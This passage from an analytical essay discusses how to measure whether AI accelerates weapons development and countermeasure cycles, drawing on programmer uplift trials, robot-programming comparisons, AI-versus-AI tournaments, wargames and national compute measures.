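| METR, from August 2025 | 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial | More than 800 tasks from their own projects | 18% less time for returning programmers, 4% less for new ones |
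| Anthropic, August 2025 | Two teams of four | Four robot tasks that both teams finished | 181 minutes with AI, 361 without |
| Ilie and colleagues, June 2026 | One model, three runs | The same four tasks | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

METR considers its second trial unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks in case the trial made them do those tasks without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has two tasks like that and eight others that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37 percent. If the programmer submitted only the other eight tasks, the measured saving would be 10 percent.

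Weapons laboratories could soon have the same problem, so they should measure how long engineers take without AI while some are still willing to work that way. METR is considering fixed tasks, which would stop participants from choosing what to submit, and shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

The robot trials have different weaknesses. Each group had only one team, and much of the gap arose because the team without AI believed some false information online and gave up on the easiest way to connect to its robot. The comparison also covers only the four tasks that everyone finished. The newer model was about 38 times as fast as the unaided team on those tasks, but it failed to make the robot push the ball back with enough control. Ilie and colleagues report that a researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch by itself, and they think current models could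 probably do so with more time and better supporting software. A study of weapons design that timed only the successful steps could likewise show a large speedup even if the resulting missile didn't work.

Trials therefore need to include physical work and last long enough for participants to reach the hard parts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, but this doesn't show how much it would help them at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial design that can measure practical help of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group with leading AI models or a group with only the internet. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour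 sessions. A defence ministry could run a similar trial in which professional engineers designed, built and flew an interceptor drone, and record how long each stage took.

### Upgrades and responses

Counting new versions of a weapon would exaggerate the pace of progress, because many versions make no difference to the enemy. An upgrade should count only if it restores or increases the weapon's effect against the defences then in service. The specialists who dismantle Russian drones in Ukraine could date each modification and match it with changes in interception rates. Estimates of the countermeasure cycle in Ukraine range from a week to six months, partly because people count different things.

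Measuring response time requires at least four dates: when the weapon was first used, when the other side understood it, when a countermeasure first worked, and when enough units had it. Researchers could use these dates to see which stages AI had shortened. Ukraine and its NATO partners could collect them, but they have good reasons not to publish them, since doing so could reveal to an enemy which countermeasures work. Secrecy also distorts the intervals, because a state may save finished upgrades for a later battle, making its weapons seem to improve more slowly than they do.

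Upgrades that arrive faster while responses stay slow would favour the proponents. A proportional speedup of both would not by itself favour either view.

### Contests with unequal AI

An experiment can test what happens when one side has much better AI, which field data from Ukraine can't show. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,680 tournaments between pairs of AI models. Each tournament had 15 rounds, and in each round both models edited their programs, which then competed at games such as poker or simulated tank combat. The models could study records of earlier rounds before editing again.

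Based on the ratings in *CodeClash*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would win about 72 percent of tournaments against Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and about 93 percent against Qwen3 Coder, the lowest-rated of the eight models. In this setting, a modest lead in AI was a real advantage, but the weaker model could still sometimes win.

Models recovered badly after losing a round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 percent of rounds overall but less than a third of those right after a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to rethink a failing strategy. Some of the drop must come from the strength of the opponent, because a model loses more often to strong opponents and usually faces the same one in the next round.

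The experimenters also let three of the models read each other's previous programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at its opponent's program in 99 percent of rounds, yet its share of wins fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 looked in 13 percent of rounds and gained 7.8 points. If military AI behaved the same way, early warning of a weapon would help the lagging side less than the R/T model suggests. These models date from late 2025, though, and newer ones may make better use of their opponents' programs.

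*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When defenders had to keep their services running and keep intruders out, their success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of breaking in. This counts against the idea that attackers always have the advantage, though a real difference can go undetected in a small number of contests.

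A military version could use real drones and jammers on a test range. The attacking team would get an AI model that was 0, 6, 12 or 24 months newer than the defending team's, and the organisers would record the share of time the defenders had no effective countermeasure. Many teams would have to take part, each playing both roles, so that a few talented engineers didn't decide the result. Proponents would gain evidence they now lack if that share kept rising as the gap between the models widened, and skeptics would if the share levelled off because nets, decoys and dispersal kept working.

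The same AI-equipped attackers could also face two teams of defenders, one well trained and one poorly trained. This would test Weisiger's prediction that AGI would help much less against an advanced military that lacks AGI than against a force unprepared for modern war.

### Countermeasures that outlast one weapon

The share g is the easiest of these quantities to overlook, and a toy arms race shows why it matters. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The specialists it designed to beat particular opponents collectively defeated or matched 283 of 294 programs written by people, but any single specialist beat only about 28 percent.

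If an army's existing countermeasures stopped 28 percent of new weapons, the weapons that required a new countermeasure would arrive only 1.4 times as far apart as new weapons overall. If they stopped 80 percent, those weapons would arrive five times as far apart.

Kumar and colleagues also made each new program fight all of its predecessors. Over many rounds, the programs became better at beating human-designed programs they had never fought. This suggests that a lagging side could use AI to develop broad defences by training them against many past and imagined weapons. A leading side could likewise train its weapons against many defences.

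Armies could measure g directly by keeping old countermeasures in storage and testing every new weapon against them. The United States could do this with its own weapons and with captured ones, but would probably classify the results because they would list weaknesses. If a high share of old countermeasures still worked against AI-designed weapons, that would favour skeptics, while a falling share would favour proponents, especially if AI had deliberately searched for designs that defeat old defences.

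### Wargames

Wargames can't measure the speed of research, because the people who write the rules decide how quickly new weapons appear. SCSP held a series of tabletop exercises with technologists and military planners while revising its strategy, and now regards "the velocity of adaptation" as the source of military superiority. Such exercises can help planners notice problems, but a game that gives one side faster upgrades can't prove that AI would provide them.

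War games are more useful for studying what leaders would do with an advantage. Organisers could give some teams a weapon that their rivals can't counter for two months, and give other teams one that can't be countered for two years. If most teams with the two-month advantage chose not to attack, a rapid series of brief advantages would look less dangerous. But players don't risk losing real cities, so they may attack more readily than a president would.

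### Measures of national AI capacity

In their paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues propose two simple measures of the AI resources available to a country. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models generate) or another useful unit. Quality matters because a weak model may not produce a good missile design no matter how much text it generates. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that capacity coming online.

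A country can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose country A has ten units of AI capacity and country B has only two. A's military can use 5 percent of that capacity immediately but needs a year to get the rest from private companies, while B's military can use half of B's capacity within a month. From the end of the first month until the end of the year, B has one unit working on weapons and A has half a unit.

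Outsiders can estimate some of this from public data. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace puts the largest US technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of US GDP. Mobilisation time is harder to observe because it depends on contracts, security clearances and emergency plans, but a government could measure its own by holding drills.

Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could generate in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Neither figure measures weapons output, and they judge that either the models aren't yet good enough to turn so much output into a fundamental change in national power, or nobody has found the right way to use it.

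They also ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. If a tenfold increase only doubled the speed of research, the research in the earlier example of a 60-month weapons programme would take 18 months instead of 36. The country would finish the programme in 42 months, about 1.4 times as fast. Its armed forces would still have to adopt the weapon. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* worries that US companies will lead the world in AI breakthroughs while the government is slow to use them.

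A more informative measure would be the number of new designs per year that pass a live test against current defences, but outsiders would find this far harder to collect than data on chip spending.

### What the results could settle

Most available evidence comes from opponents with similar technology, and even the unequal contests in *CodeClash* involved fairly small gaps. If Claude's rating had kept improving at the rate implied by the two Sonnet models, a one-year lead would have meant winning about 95 percent of tournaments. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold that long, and a win rate in a programming game doesn't show how badly the loser of a war would fare.

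Results from today's AI can also go out of date quickly. The model that helped the robotics team in August 2025 couldn't do the tasks alone, but less than a year later a newer one did four of them about 19 times as fast as that team. Researchers should therefore repeat the same tests with each generation of models to track the trend. Weisiger expects many of the military benefits of AI's speed to appear well before AGI does, which is a reason to think such tests would be relevant.

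Rodriguez notes that no trial can safely reproduce the decisive case, a real first strike against its actual target. Experiments with familiar weapons also can't rule out an invention nobody has imagined.

Fair-minded people should still change their minds gradually. Someone who thinks the two views equally likely, and then sees a result three times as likely if the proponents are right, should go from 50 to 75 percent confidence in the proponents' view. A second, independent result of the same strength should raise that to 90 percent.

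A skeptic should be most persuaded if defenders with good but older AI kept falling further behind in a series of physical contests as the attackers' lead in AI grew, and if real programmes also reached troops in a fraction of the usual time. A proponent should become much more doubtful if old defences kept stopping most new designs, or if defenders still responded quickly even when the attackers' AI was two years ahead. Faster design work alone, or a larger national stock of chips, should change either view only a little.
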